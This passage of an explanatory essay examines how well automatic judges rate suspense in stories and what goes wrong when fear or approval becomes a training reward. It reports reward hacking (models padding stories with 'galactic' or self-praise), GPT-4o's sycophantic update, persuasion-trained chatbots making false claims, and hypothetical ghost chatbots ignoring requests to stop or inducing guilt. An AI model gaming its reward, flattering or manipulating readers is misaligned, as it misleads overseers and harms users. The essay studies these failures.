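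The developer should choose the audiences before seeing the ratings, because dividing readers in enough different ways will eventually produce a difference by chance. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups people by how similarly they label things. This can reveal a division that nobody thought to ask about, but the developer should confirm it with new readers. If the doll story divides them too, the developer might be able to predict who will give it a 9 by asking readers about dolls.

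## Do automatic judges detect tension or only its surface signs?

Readers who disagree about how frightening a ghost story is may each be reporting their own fear accurately. An automatic judge is useful only if its scores predict those reports.

Joan's evening shows why that could be hard. Neither the plain version nor the forewarned one contains urgent language or a named emotion, so a judge that relies on those signs has no basis for scoring them differently. To tell them apart, a judge must connect the creak with the man who sat down on the attic stairs at four o'clock.

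### Four suspense experiments rerun on language models

In *Do Language Models Agree with Humans Perceptions of Suspense in Stories?*, Matlin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave language models the stories and instructions from four earlier experiments on people. The stories were Gerrig and Bernardo's James Bond excerpts, the American and Hungarian stories that readers had rated after each fifth of the text, the story about the liver transplant, and "The Sandman". The models read all of these except the Bond excerpts one passage at a time, without seeing what came next. The researchers ran each model three times and compared its average rating with the readers' average.

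They report results for ten models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and 70B, Gemma 2 9B and 27B, Qwen2 72B, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and WizardLM-2 8x22B. These are all old now, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on 2026 models, so the results show what can go wrong with a judge but not how often it goes wrong today.

The models did best when the researchers reduced each rating to yes or no, counting anything above the middle of the scale as suspenseful. On the Bond excerpts, the models then agreed with readers every time. But readers had rated all of these excerpts above the middle, even the ones that the original researchers had made less suspenseful, so a program that always answered yes would also have agreed with them every time.

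On the other three sets, the models' average accuracy was 74 percent for the short stories, 69 percent for the transplant story and 81 percent for "The Sandman". A program that answered yes to every passage would be right 68 percent of the time on the transplant story and 83 percent on "The Sandman", the same as Llama 2 7B's results. The average model therefore seems to have done little or no better than such a program. Matlin and colleagues conclude that models can tell whether a text is intended to be suspenseful, but these stories have too few calm passages to test that properly.

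The models were poor at estimating how much suspense readers felt. On the three sets of divided stories, they were typically off by 2.5 to 3 points on scales of at least seven points. The average error published for the Bond excerpts is even larger, but it can't be right, because models and readers both rated every excerpt above the middle of a seven-point scale and so couldn't have differed by that much.

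A judge that always scores two points too high can still rank passages correctly, so Matlin and colleagues also checked whether the models' ratings rose and fell with readers' ratings. They usually did in the transplant story and "The Sandman". The models were much less reliable at turning points, where readers' suspense stopped rising and began to fall, or the reverse. A developer trying to find where a draft loses its tension needs the judge to be right at those points.

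The models also missed passages that, like Joan's creaking stair, were suspenseful only because of what had come before. To check whether the prompt was the cause, the researchers asked for ratings "in relation to the storyline so far", but this made no significant difference. They conclude that the models were responding to cues within each passage rather than keeping track of the whole story.

### What scrambling the stories showed

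Matlin and colleagues then altered the Bond excerpts and the transplant story in 11 ways, which included shuffling the sentences, replacing words with their opposites, adding typing errors, and putting the whole text into a simple cipher. They expected people to find these versions less suspenseful, since someone struggling to read a text has less attention left to worry about what will happen. For most of the alterations, the models' average rating changed by less than a point.

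But nobody asked people to read the altered stories, so we don't know how far the ratings should have fallen. Some alterations give no reason to expect any fall. Changing the patient's name from Robert to Alex, for example, doesn't make his operation less worrying. A model that can still follow a story despite typing errors should give it the same rating as before, and an unchanged rating suggests that the model isn't just reacting to the surface of the text.

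Another alteration inserted irrelevant sentences, including two about a man who can't find his hidden watch. The models rated the transplant story higher with these additions, which the researchers count against them. But the higher ratings may be partly justified, since some readers might also wonder about the watch.

Shuffling sentences and reversing meanings are better tests because they damage the story itself. One altered passage describes the boy's situation as "noncritical". If a judge rates that version as highly for suspense as the original, it has probably missed what is at stake. However, the Bond novels were in the models' training data, so a model may have recognised a scrambled excerpt and rated the original from memory.

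One alteration deleted sentences according to their emotional tone. In the published example, it removed the sentence saying that the boy might not survive the wait for his new liver, which is similar to removing the man from Joan's attic stairs. A test that removed only such sentences and had people rate both versions would be more informative than one that used a cipher.

### High marks for literary nonsense

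Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, has tested newer models, from OpenAI's GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, he began with three plain sentences in which a man walks down a rainy street and sees a surveillance camera, and asked the models to rate the text's literary quality out of ten. He then changed the text repeatedly, adding technical jargon, references to the body and film noir atmosphere, until it meant almost nothing.

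The models consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with reasoning switched on. One high-scoring version included the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". The news report doesn't include the scores, so it is hard to tell how large the effect was.

Heilig asked about literary quality, and the models' ratings of suspense might have been more reliable. But dark, bodily language is common in horror, so it's worth checking whether that language alone raises suspense scores. A developer could add a few such phrases to the plain version of Joan's evening and see whether its score goes up.

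The developer should write new phrases for the test. After Heilig published a similar experiment, he noticed that GPT described some of his phrases as a "literary experiment". He suspects that OpenAI had modified the model to recognise them, which wouldn't necessarily stop it from praising other nonsense.

People can also be impressed by prose they don't understand. Henry Shevlin, of the University of Cambridge, told the news agency AFP that it wasn't clear to him that people are very different, since almost every form of intelligence has blind spots. But an automatic judge has to predict readers' reactions, so it needs to share their blind spots. Different readers also have different weaknesses, which partly cancel out in a panel, whereas a single model has the same weakness when judging every story.

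Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, found evidence that judges respond to more than impressive vocabulary. He weakened one feature at a time in five well-known literary passages and had DeepSeek R1 rate each version out of ten. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered the rating by only 0.4 points on average, while simplifying the structure lowered it by 2.8 and replacing the author's distinctive voice with a generic one lowered it by 2.3.

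The two results are compatible, because strange words might raise a dull text's score even if replacing the rarer words in a fine passage lowers its score only slightly. R1 may also have scored the originals higher because they are famous. In a related test, it named the author or the work while assessing 6 of 30 texts, all from the top two quality levels. Moëll mainly changed style, so the results don't show whether a judge would detect the man on the attic stairs.

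### Perfect scores that people didn't give

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, August 2026) compared an automatic judge with ordinary readers. The study used 100 amateur stories from Reddit, and five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote 20 stories each. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, and 115 people rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, without knowing who had written each one. The table shows five of these qualities.

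| Quality | People on human stories | People on AI stories | Judge on human stories | Judge on AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

The judge gave every AI story a perfect score for six of the 11 qualities. A developer couldn't use those scores to choose between the five models or between two drafts by the same model.

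People also rated the AI stories slightly higher on ten of the 11 qualities, though most of the differences were not significant. The exception was surprise, on which people rated the human stories slightly higher, again not significantly, while the judge still preferred the AI stories. Among the human stories, the judge's surprise scores had almost no correlation with people's (0.01).

Part of that failure may be due to the human ratings. More than 90 percent of the readers were native Italian speakers, and many may have read the human-written stories in a machine translation. Each story also had only about 2.2 ratings. If these were as unreliable as HANNA's ratings of surprise, even a perfect judge would have reached only about 0.3 on the correlation measure Tutone and colleagues used, though that is still far above the actual result of 0.01.

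The set-up also made accurate scoring harder. Llama 3.3 is an older model, and the prompt told it to give a score and a short justification without showing any reasoning. Tutone and colleagues tested no other judge, so their results don't show that a stronger one would give perfect scores as often.

### Whether judges favour their own work

Tutone and colleagues describe their judge, Llama 3.3, as preferring its own kind of writing. It hadn't written any of the stories, so it can't have been favouring its own work. It may have favoured features common to model-written prose, such as fluency or plenty of detail.

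In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections of story ingredients instead of prose. They gave ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a list of 200 one-sentence ingredients and had each model repeatedly pick the 20 that would make the best story. The models then rated one another's selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities.

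Without labels, seven of the ten models rated their own selections higher on average. But some models made better selections, and some gave higher scores overall. After the researchers adjusted for these differences and left out two models that gave nearly everything the same few scores, the overall preference for their own selections disappeared.

The researchers then took selections that each judge had scored about equally and labelled them as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The label "your own" raised the score by 0.43 points on average, whether or not it was true. The actual author made no detectable difference. Compared with their unlabelled ratings, six of the judges raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them.

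Since the models judged no prose, the experiment can't rule out a preference for a familiar style, but it does show that a developer should remove any hint of authorship. This is easy to overlook when a model drafts a story and then scores it in the same conversation. People have a similar bias, but swapping the authors' names affected them less than it affected the 13 AI judges in the Queneau experiment, also described in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI* (Haverals and Martin, 2025).

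### Does the *New Yorker* result show that judges miss tension?

On EQ-Bench, where Claude Sonnet 4 scores stories on 22 criteria, three leading models average between 82 and 84. *New Yorker* stories average 78.6. Sui and colleagues infer that the rubric is missing tension. Their argument has four steps:

1. The *New Yorker* stories are better than the models' stories.
2. The rubric scores them lower, so it must be leaving out something that makes them better.
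3. None of the 22 criteria directly covers tension, and the endings of the *New Yorker* stories are harder to predict.
4. The missing quality is therefore tension.

They assume the first step because they consider it implausible that a model writing a story in one go could surpass professionals who revise for months and whose work then has to win over the magazine's editors. This is reasonable, and they cite studies that support it. But those studies date from 2024 and 2025, and none had readers compare these *New Yorker* stories with the newer models' stories. Trained and general readers also disagree about what is better.

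Even if the *New Yorker* stories are better, tension may not be the reason. They are also more than twice as long as the models' stories, so a program that ranked stories by length would put them first without detecting any tension.

The gap is also small, at 3.3 points. The ten leading models average 81.9, with a margin of error of 0.6, and the *New Yorker* stories have a margin of 2.8, so the gap is probably real but could be much smaller.

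The planning experiment gives better evidence because it doesn't depend on the magazine's reputation. Planning raised the late no-rate, the share of wrong guesses about the ending in the last fifth of a story, for all three models. The rubric score rose by 3.0 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but fell by 1.1 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.6 for GPT-5.2. None of these changes was statistically significant, so the rubric barely reacts when a story keeps its ending open for much longer. That would mean the rubric misses tension only if the no-rate measures tension, which has hardly been tested with readers.

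Sui and colleagues also argue that when a rubric does include tension, judges tend to reward "surface markers of drama like urgent language or explicit emotional labels". Their main text reports no experiment to support this. A developer could test it by writing the plain and forewarned versions of Joan's evening in both calm and urgent wording, which makes four versions. In the urgent wording, the stair shrieks and Joan's heart hammers, but readers learn nothing new about the danger. If the warning about the man on the attic stairs affects readers more than the urgent wording does, but the urgent wording affects the judge's scores more, the judge is scoring surface signs.

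### How far better judging helps

Defenders of automatic judges can reply that most of these failures come from old models or careless set-ups. *Steering Readerly Dynamics* supports this argument. Its judge, GPT-5.4-mini, read each story passage by passage with a prompt written for suspense and gave scores from 0 to 100. These scores broadly followed the average ratings of ten people.

When the judge's scores for two points in the same story differed by less than 10, it was hard to tell which point people found more suspenseful. Larger gaps were more reliable. However, a judge can often choose correctly between two points in one story by assuming that suspense builds towards the end, so this result doesn't show that it could choose between two drafts. The 10-point threshold also may not apply to another judge or prompt.

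Strong judges can also match an individual reader on some questions about a story. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), the judge Gemini-3-Flash had an average correlation of 0.44 with the median of three people's ratings, while the correlations for two smaller judges were 0.25 and 0.30. A typical person's correlation with the median of the other two was 0.40. This comparison slightly favours Gemini, because a median of three ratings is steadier than a median of two. The questions were about whether a story was logical and complete, not whether it was suspenseful.

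Asking a judge to work through the story before scoring it helps a little. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) reports that judges' scores correlated 3.6 to 16.6 percent more strongly with human ratings when the judges first mapped which events caused which. A correlation of 0.50 would rise to between 0.52 and 0.58. For suspense, the map would also need to include what the reader knows at each point, since the events of Joan's evening are the same whether or not the narrator mentions the man.

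An automatic judge's explanation may not show what determined its score. Moëll found that DeepSeek R1 praised the vocabulary of passages in its reasoning, but its scores hardly fell when he simplified that vocabulary.

Using several judges seems an obvious safeguard, but it helps only if they make different mistakes. If each judge's typical error is s and the errors of any two judges correlate at c, the typical error of the average of n judges is

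s × √(c + (1 − c)/n)

If each judge is typically off by 10 points, the average of five judges with unrelated errors is off by about 4.5 points. If their errors correlate at 0.8, the average is off by about 9.2 points, so the four extra judges reduce the error by less than one point.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) used a combined judge that had agreed well with people on the 97 older stories rated for psychological depth. The judge then compared 60 pairs of newer stories, each with one story by a model that reasons before answering and one by a model that doesn't. It preferred the reasoning model's story 98.3 percent of the time, while people preferred it 55.2 percent of the time. The judge's margins could have been tiny, since a win rate counts even a trivial advantage as a win. But a developer who looked only at the judge's percentage would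 have greatly overestimated how often readers preferred the reasoning model's stories.

Repeated scoring has similar limits. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *SAGE*, had a model score 100 stories over several rounds of reflection, and argue that such methods can be reliable enough for measurement. But a judge can score consistently because it always prefers phrases like "existential void", whether or not the story is tense.

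### Which uses survive

Automatic judges are safest to use for catching clear failures, such as incoherent drafts or stories that ignore the prompt. On EQ-Bench's rubric, the scores of unselected amateur stories and *New Yorker* fiction differ by more than 30 points, and a gap that large is unlikely to come from a quirk in the judge's scoring.

A judge can also help an editor find long stretches of a draft where suspense seems flat. A person should then read those passages in context, because a threat from several pages earlier may make a quiet scene suspenseful. The judge is less reliable at identifying the exact moment when tension peaks.

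Comparing two models is harder to defend, because scoring more stories won't remove a judge's preference for ornate wording or a familiar style. The comparison is reasonable if the judge has already predicted readers' choices between similar stories. This is possible, since one judge matched the majority of readers in 82.5 percent of suspense comparisons. The developer should check the judge against people again before using it on a new kind of story, as *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* advises.

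An automatic score can't yet settle a close choice between two good ghost stories, or establish that model-written horror is more frightening than human-written horror. Human readers are still needed for both, and they can judge the stories without knowing who wrote them or which ones the automatic judge preferred.

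## What happens when emotional effect becomes the training target?

A developer who has checked a fear score against readers' reactions may also want to train a model on it. Training demands more of the score than testing does, because the stories in a test weren't written with the score in mind. Training makes the model more likely to write stories like those that score well, including ones that score well only because of errors in the score.

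### How selection finds a score's mistakes

Suppose a program scores ghost stories by adding two things together:

score = quality + gore bonus

Quality is how good an experience the story gives its readers. The gore bonus is whatever the program adds because the story is bloody. Both average zero and vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 for quality and 2 for the bonus.

This score is poor but still has some use. It corresponds to picking the better of two random stories about 65 percent of the time. That is slightly below the 68 percent that made a judge useful for comparing models, as long as neither model wrote bloodier stories than the other.

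The developer now uses the same score to choose the best of 100 stories. The two parts together have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24. The highest of 100 random draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning story scores about 5.6 points above average. Each part contributes to that gain in proportion to its variance, which is 1 for quality and 4 for the bonus, so about 1.1 points come from quality and 4.5 from gore. Choosing by quality alone would have raised quality by about 2.5 points.

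The winner is still better than an average story. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a proof covers cases like this one: if a score is true quality plus independent noise of this kind, quality keeps rising as the score rises, only more slowly. For quality to fall, something else has to go wrong. The simplest possibility is that gore does no harm in moderation but spoils a story in excess. Suppose every point of gore bonus above 3 costs readers half a point of quality, and the program doesn't register the damage:

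| Best story out of | Gain in score | Gain in quality if gore is harmless | Gain in quality if excess gore does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 8.6 | 1.7 | −0.2 |

A developer who looked only at the score would see steady progress, but in the last row the chosen story is worse than one picked at random.

### How far a developer can push a learned reward

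Measuring this effect with human raters would take a very large number of ratings, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a large reward model instead. They treated its scores as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers to ordinary instructions. They trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, then optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

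For choosing the best of n answers, this curve fitted the results:

true gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the original model would usually write. Choosing the best of 100 answers gives a d of about 1.9. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks when d reaches α/(2β) and falls to zero when d is twice that. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve to results for up to 1,000 answers and used it to correctly predict the results for 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with a slightly different formula.

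Larger reward models and more data both helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. A common safeguard is to penalise the writing model for moving away from its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty worked no better than stopping the training early, though the researchers warn that the result might differ with other settings.

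Those models are long out of date. A study with newer ones, by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. Roughly,

largest gain ∝ √(the smaller of K and log M)

where K is the KL divergence the developer allows and M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model. The logarithm is bad news for anyone who hopes to buy their way out with more data. By this rule, going from 4,000 comparisons to 40,000 would raise the ceiling by only about 13 percent. Pushing K far beyond log M adds no further gain and risks making the answers worse.

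Aouad and colleagues compare the process to using noisy preferences to pick from random draws, much as in the ghost-story example. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large reward model instead of people and tested general chatbot prompts instead of fiction, so nobody knows whether readers' fear would follow the same curve.

### Why every story became galactic

Baldo and colleagues observed reward hacking in fiction in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model, to write stories that scored higher on a LitBench reward model, which had learned from Reddit votes. At each of 200 steps, the model wrote 16 stories for each of 32 prompts, and the training made it more likely to write like the higher-scoring ones.

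The researchers ran EQ-Bench on versions of the model saved during training to see whether the stories were really improving. The reward kept rising, but the EQ-Bench score peaked at 58.9 and fell to 54.8 by the end. By then, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt had asked for.

A judge who reads only one story about a galactic empire has no reason to mark it down, because repetition is visible only across stories written for many prompts. A developer training a model to write frightening stories should therefore read a few dozen of them side by side. A judge who scores stories one at a time may rate the hundredth story about a child's voice from an empty nursery as highly as the first.

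The researchers also tried to catch such habits during training by changing the reward:

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

They didn't write the penalties themselves. The procedure was roughly this:

1. Every five steps, a large language model called GLM 5.2 read 32 recent stories along with their scores.
2. It looked for faults in the stories that the reward model had scored highly, and could add one new penalty describing such a fault.
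3. A smaller language model checked every new story against the current penalties.
4. A penalty dropped off the list once none of the sampled stories triggered it.

The table compares the two ways of training. The last column is the average score from the reward model over the later part of training.

| Training reward | Best EQ-Bench score | Final EQ-Bench score | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
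| Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Reward model with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Taken at face value, the gap of 1.26 in the last column means the reward model predicted that people would choose the story from the first row about 78 percent of the time.

The list of penalties is the most useful part for horror writers. GLM 5.2's first entry, at step 10, was for false profundity, meaning dialogue that sounds deep but contradicts itself or goes round in circles. Three more, between steps 25 and 45, were for excessive length. The entry at step 40 was for "overblown cosmic-scale power creep", with the example of a sheep whose existence prevents the destruction of a continent. This is gratuitous escalation of the stakes instead of the gore. The model was also making it easier for the characters to win. A later penalty was for villains who give up their beliefs after one short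 speech, which would end the suspense just when it ought to be building.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. EQ-Bench relies on an LLM judge, which can be unreliable, and the judge here was GLM 5.2, the same model that wrote the penalties. It may have favoured the second model's stories partly because they avoided faults it had identified. The researchers had two other models rescore a parallel experiment on counselling conversations, which confirmed the pattern, but they didn't do this for the stories, and no human readers compared the stories. The word "galactic" is the firmest evidence that something went wrong, because it can be detected without a judge.

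Another option is to repair the reward model. In the counselling experiment, Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 training pairs that showed it the habits the writing model had used to exploit it. The repaired version was about as accurate as before on held-out pairs (78.6 percent against 78.5), but training a writing model on it went wrong in the same way, mostly through new habits. Similarly, if a developer retrained a fear-scoring model to ignore blood, the next writing model might rely on whispering children instead.

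### When the more accurate judge is the worse teacher

A natural approach is to train on whichever reward model best predicts people's choices. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a scalar reward model trained on 200,000 comparisons and a generative one, trained on far fewer, that wrote a critique of two texts before scoring them. Both were used on Chinese writing tasks. On held-out pairs of creative and cultural writing, the scalar model picked the preferred text 64.7 percent of the time and the generative model 57.5 percent.

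They ranked in the opposite order when used as training rewards. The researchers measured how long each trained model's responses were and how much of each response was unnecessary explanation or self-praise, but they don't give the units.

| Reward used in training | Average length | Explanation and self-praise |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 1,872 | 417 |
| Generative model | 1,292 | 58 |

More than a fifth of the first model's average response was text telling users how well it had met their request. Without that text, its responses were still about 18 percent longer than the second model's.

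Some of its responses also turned into gibberish. It still scored 8.87 on WritingBench, a public test, which was the highest score in the comparison. The model trained with the generative reward scored 8.29. On the team's own test, however, it scored 2.83 and the generative-reward model scored 3.84. That test also used a reward model, but a different one that the team had fitted to people's judgements of the same tasks.

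The two runs also used different training methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the written critique. The generative reward model compared each response with another from the same batch, so a model that padded all its responses equally would gain nothing from the padding. Comparing responses this way may matter more than the critique. The human evidence is also weaker. In a second experiment, which began with a model that already wrote well, people compared 166 pairs of responses. They preferred the generative-reward version in 28 pairs and the scalar version in 18, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and called the rest ties.

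Still, accuracy on existing pairs is a weak guide to how a reward will behave in training. Few texts in those pairs end with praise for their own effect, so a reward model can score well on them without having learned to penalize it. A developer would easily spot a ghost story that closed with a paragraph about how chilling it had been, but might miss a narrator who kept remarking that the silence was terrifying.

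### Safe stories without tension

Most people use models that developers have trained on broad approval rather than on any score for stories, and these seem to have the opposite fault. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, cut off published stories partway through and had four versions of the same model, OLMo 32B, continue them. The first was the base model, which had only learned to predict text. The others came from successive stages of post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. A program then labelled the emotion in every sentence. For stories from the *New Yorker*, it found:

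| Who wrote the continuation | Conflict | Surprise or curiosity | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original author | 20% | 21% | 29% |
| Base model | 47% | 33% | 13% |
| Model after all post-training | 7.5% | 13% | 45% |

The base model wrote more than twice as much conflict as the human authors, but after post-training it wrote less than half as much as they did. Its changes of topic also became more even, whereas human authors tend to stay on one topic and then jump to another.

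OLMo may be an extreme case. Post-training also lowered the combined share of conflict and surprise in all three other model families the researchers checked, from 55–68 percent to 33–39 percent. That is only a little below the authors' share of 41 percent.

The labels also describe only what sentences express, so a program could reasonably classify every sentence in the forewarned version of Joan's evening as neutral. The study involved no readers and explicitly makes no claim about quality. It also can't show which part of the training caused the change.

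A second study, *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026), examined wording by giving 28 models the beginning of a story. It compared the author's next sentence with the one each model wrote, using the model's own probabilities to measure how surprising each sentence was. The human sentences were typically two to four times as surprising. In most model families, the gap was wider for the post-trained versions than for the base models, although it hardly changed for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small.

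A model assigns fairly high probability to its own sentences because it has just chosen them. To account for this, Sui measured how strongly each sentence depended on what came before. By that measure too, the models' sentences followed more predictably from the story so far. The gap on this measure was about a quarter wider for creative writing than for news and essays.

It is less clear whether the missing surprise matters to readers. The paper concludes that the gap "strongly correlates with writing quality", but the average correlations were only 0.07 to 0.11 in magnitude, and the quality scores came from a reward model. Surprising wording also isn't the same as suspense, and training a model to increase measured surprise would reward it for writing nonsense.

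These studies, along with the finding by Sui and colleagues that leading models give away their endings early, make it likely that training for general approval produces cautious fiction. If so, a reward for fear might correct that fault, at least at first. But it could eventually lead to excessive conflict, as seen in the base model's stories.

### Has anyone trained a model to frighten people?

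No published study seems to have trained a story-writing model on a score for readers' fear. Shelley, a 2017 MIT project, came closest, but it used scariness ratings only to help select among the model's drafts, not to train the model. The researchers also didn't compare the chosen drafts with the rejected ones, so the effect of the selection is unknown.

Some rewards include tension as one of several criteria. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), the judge that supplied the training signal for stories was instructed to weigh fit to the prompt, coherence, imagery, tension and narrative substance, then answer "A" or "B". A model trained this way gets the same reward whether its story wins on tension or on imagery, so the result is weak evidence of what rewarding tension alone would do.

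Comedy researchers have come closer to training on a single emotion. *HumorGen* (2026) had a language model compare jokes in pairs, ranked them from the results, and trained a smaller model on the winners. This method relies on a language model's opinion of what is funny and doesn't require that any person laugh. An equivalent for horror would be cheap to build, but the trained model would learn to produce whatever the judging model wrongly rates as frightening.

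Developers could also skip rewards and have a model imitate frightening stories. *Creating Suspenseful Stories* argued in 2024 that this doesn't teach a model the conditions that make readers feel suspense. This is plausible because the same wording can be tense or dull depending on what readers already know. But today's models may learn more from examples than 2024 models did.

### Training on people's reactions

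The nearest evidence about human effects comes from chatbots, where developers have rewarded models for being liked and for changing minds.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, observed that even desirable qualities such as being supportive can have unintended side effects. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that one of several changes had been to add users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to the training reward. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery, and that the votes probably made the problem worse.

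The update had done well in tests before release, and users who tried it liked it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the favorable results and launched the update, then began withdrawing it three days later and called the decision to launch a mistake. Because several things changed at once and OpenAI published no figures, nobody outside the company can say how much of the harm came from the votes. But the episode shows how approval at the end of a conversation can miss the conversation's effect on the user. Similarly, a thumbs-up at the end of a ghost story can't show whether the story will keep the reader awake that night.

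*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the fear case, because its reward was based on a measured change in people's opinions. Across three experiments, almost 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with a language model and rated their agreement with a position before and after. The researchers used 56,283 of the conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, a chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

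On two open models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, shifted opinion by about 9 points, up from about 6, which matched the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. When the same models were instead trained to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations, they made more accurate claims but were no more persuasive.

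The method had much less effect on the most advanced models, adding about 0.6 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that these models' drafts were too alike for choosing among them to matter. The same would apply to ghost stories. If the standard deviations in the opening example were halved, choosing the best of 100 would produce half the gain.

Selection seems to have favoured replies packed with factual claims, and more of those claims were wrong. The errors themselves don't appear to have made the replies more persuasive, because when the researchers told one model to make things up, it produced more falsehoods but changed no more minds. So rewarding persuasion made the replies less accurate, which the reward didn't measure, even though no one had asked for false claims.

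With the galactic stories, the reward rose while the stories seem to have got worse. The persuasion experiments failed differently, because training did change people's opinions as intended but caused harm elsewhere. A fear reward could fail in either way. Its score might rise while readers felt bored, or readers might become truly frightened and enjoy the stories less. Measuring fear more accurately would help only with the first problem.

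There is also little reason to assume that AI lacks the skill to have such effects. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, who had researched the issues in advance.

### Fiction that a reader has chosen

A person who asks for a ghost story wants to be frightened, but someone who asks a chatbot for advice hasn't agreed to be made angrier, and someone who discusses politics with one hasn't asked for falsehoods. The chatbot cases therefore don't show that a model harms readers by frightening them. Accuracy also matters less in a ghost story, unless it is presented as a true account of a real house or a real murder.

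A reward gives no weight to anything left out of it. A reader who asks for a haunted house story has agreed to be frightened by what happens in it, but probably hasn't agreed to find their own street or their recently deceased mother there. Such details might well raise fear ratings, and a reward based only on those ratings would encourage them. Personal details may turn out to matter little, since giving models information about the user added less than half a point on average in the persuasion experiments. Fear could be different, because a model told that a reader is afraid of dolls can put dolls in the story.

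A reader can end a printed story by shutting the book, but in an interactive story, a chatbot playing a ghost can carry on after the reader has asked it to stop, or insist that the ghost is real. If readers rate the session as terrifying, training on those ratings will reward this behaviour. Fear ratings don't measure whether the reader still consents, so developers have to rule out such behaviour separately.

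Rewarding a model for return visits also rewards it for making readers attached. A cliffhanger brings readers back because they want to know what happens. A companion character who says it will be frightened alone in the dark if the reader leaves might also bring them back, but out of guilt. Both visits look the same in page-view counts. OpenAI admitted in 2025 that it had not yet made its research on emotional reliance part of its pre-release checks, and a horror app in which readers talk with a ghost would need such checks more than most apps.

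Most of the evidence about fear comes from adults, many of whom had sought out something frightening. Their average rating doesn't show how a ten-year-old will react, and a developer can't tell from a typed request for the scariest story possible whether a child typed it. Training on ratings from adult horror fans would therefore also set how frightening the stories are for every child who gets past the age check.

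A fear rating doesn't distinguish enjoyable fright from distress. One reader might give a story 9 out of 9 for fear and enjoy it, while another gives it 9 because it brought back a break-in they lived through. A reward that averages fear ratings treats these as equally good results, and training makes both more common. Asking readers whether they wanted to stop would separate the two cases, as would asking the next day whether they were still upset. The later question is worth the trouble because effects can last. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again after a month, more than a third of the change in opinion remained. Fright may fade faster than that, but a rating collected on the last page can't measure whether it has.

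## Should a model aim for the most fear or for the right amount?

A developer who can measure fear reliably still has to decide how much of it to reward. One option is to reward the story that frightens readers most. The other is to let the user ask for a level of fear, or a pattern such as a slow build with a shock near the end, and reward the story that comes closest to the request.

### The case for as much fear as possible

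Somebody who asks for a frightening story has asked to be frightened, and can stop reading if it gets too much. Most requests don't say how frightening the story should be, so a model aiming for the right amount would often have to guess it. Success is also easier to measure when the aim is the most fear, because readers only have to say which of two stories frightened them more. Aiming for the most fear might offset the caution that post-training tends to produce.

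A contest between stories sets no limit on how frightening they should be. Epoch AI explains that the story benchmark it tracks now re-estimates its ratings whenever models join or leave the pool, so a model's rating can change without its stories changing. A fear rating built the same way could show that this month's model writes scarier stories than last month's, but not whether either model's stories frighten anyone, or whether the new ones are so frightening that readers stop enjoying them.

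### The case for a requested level

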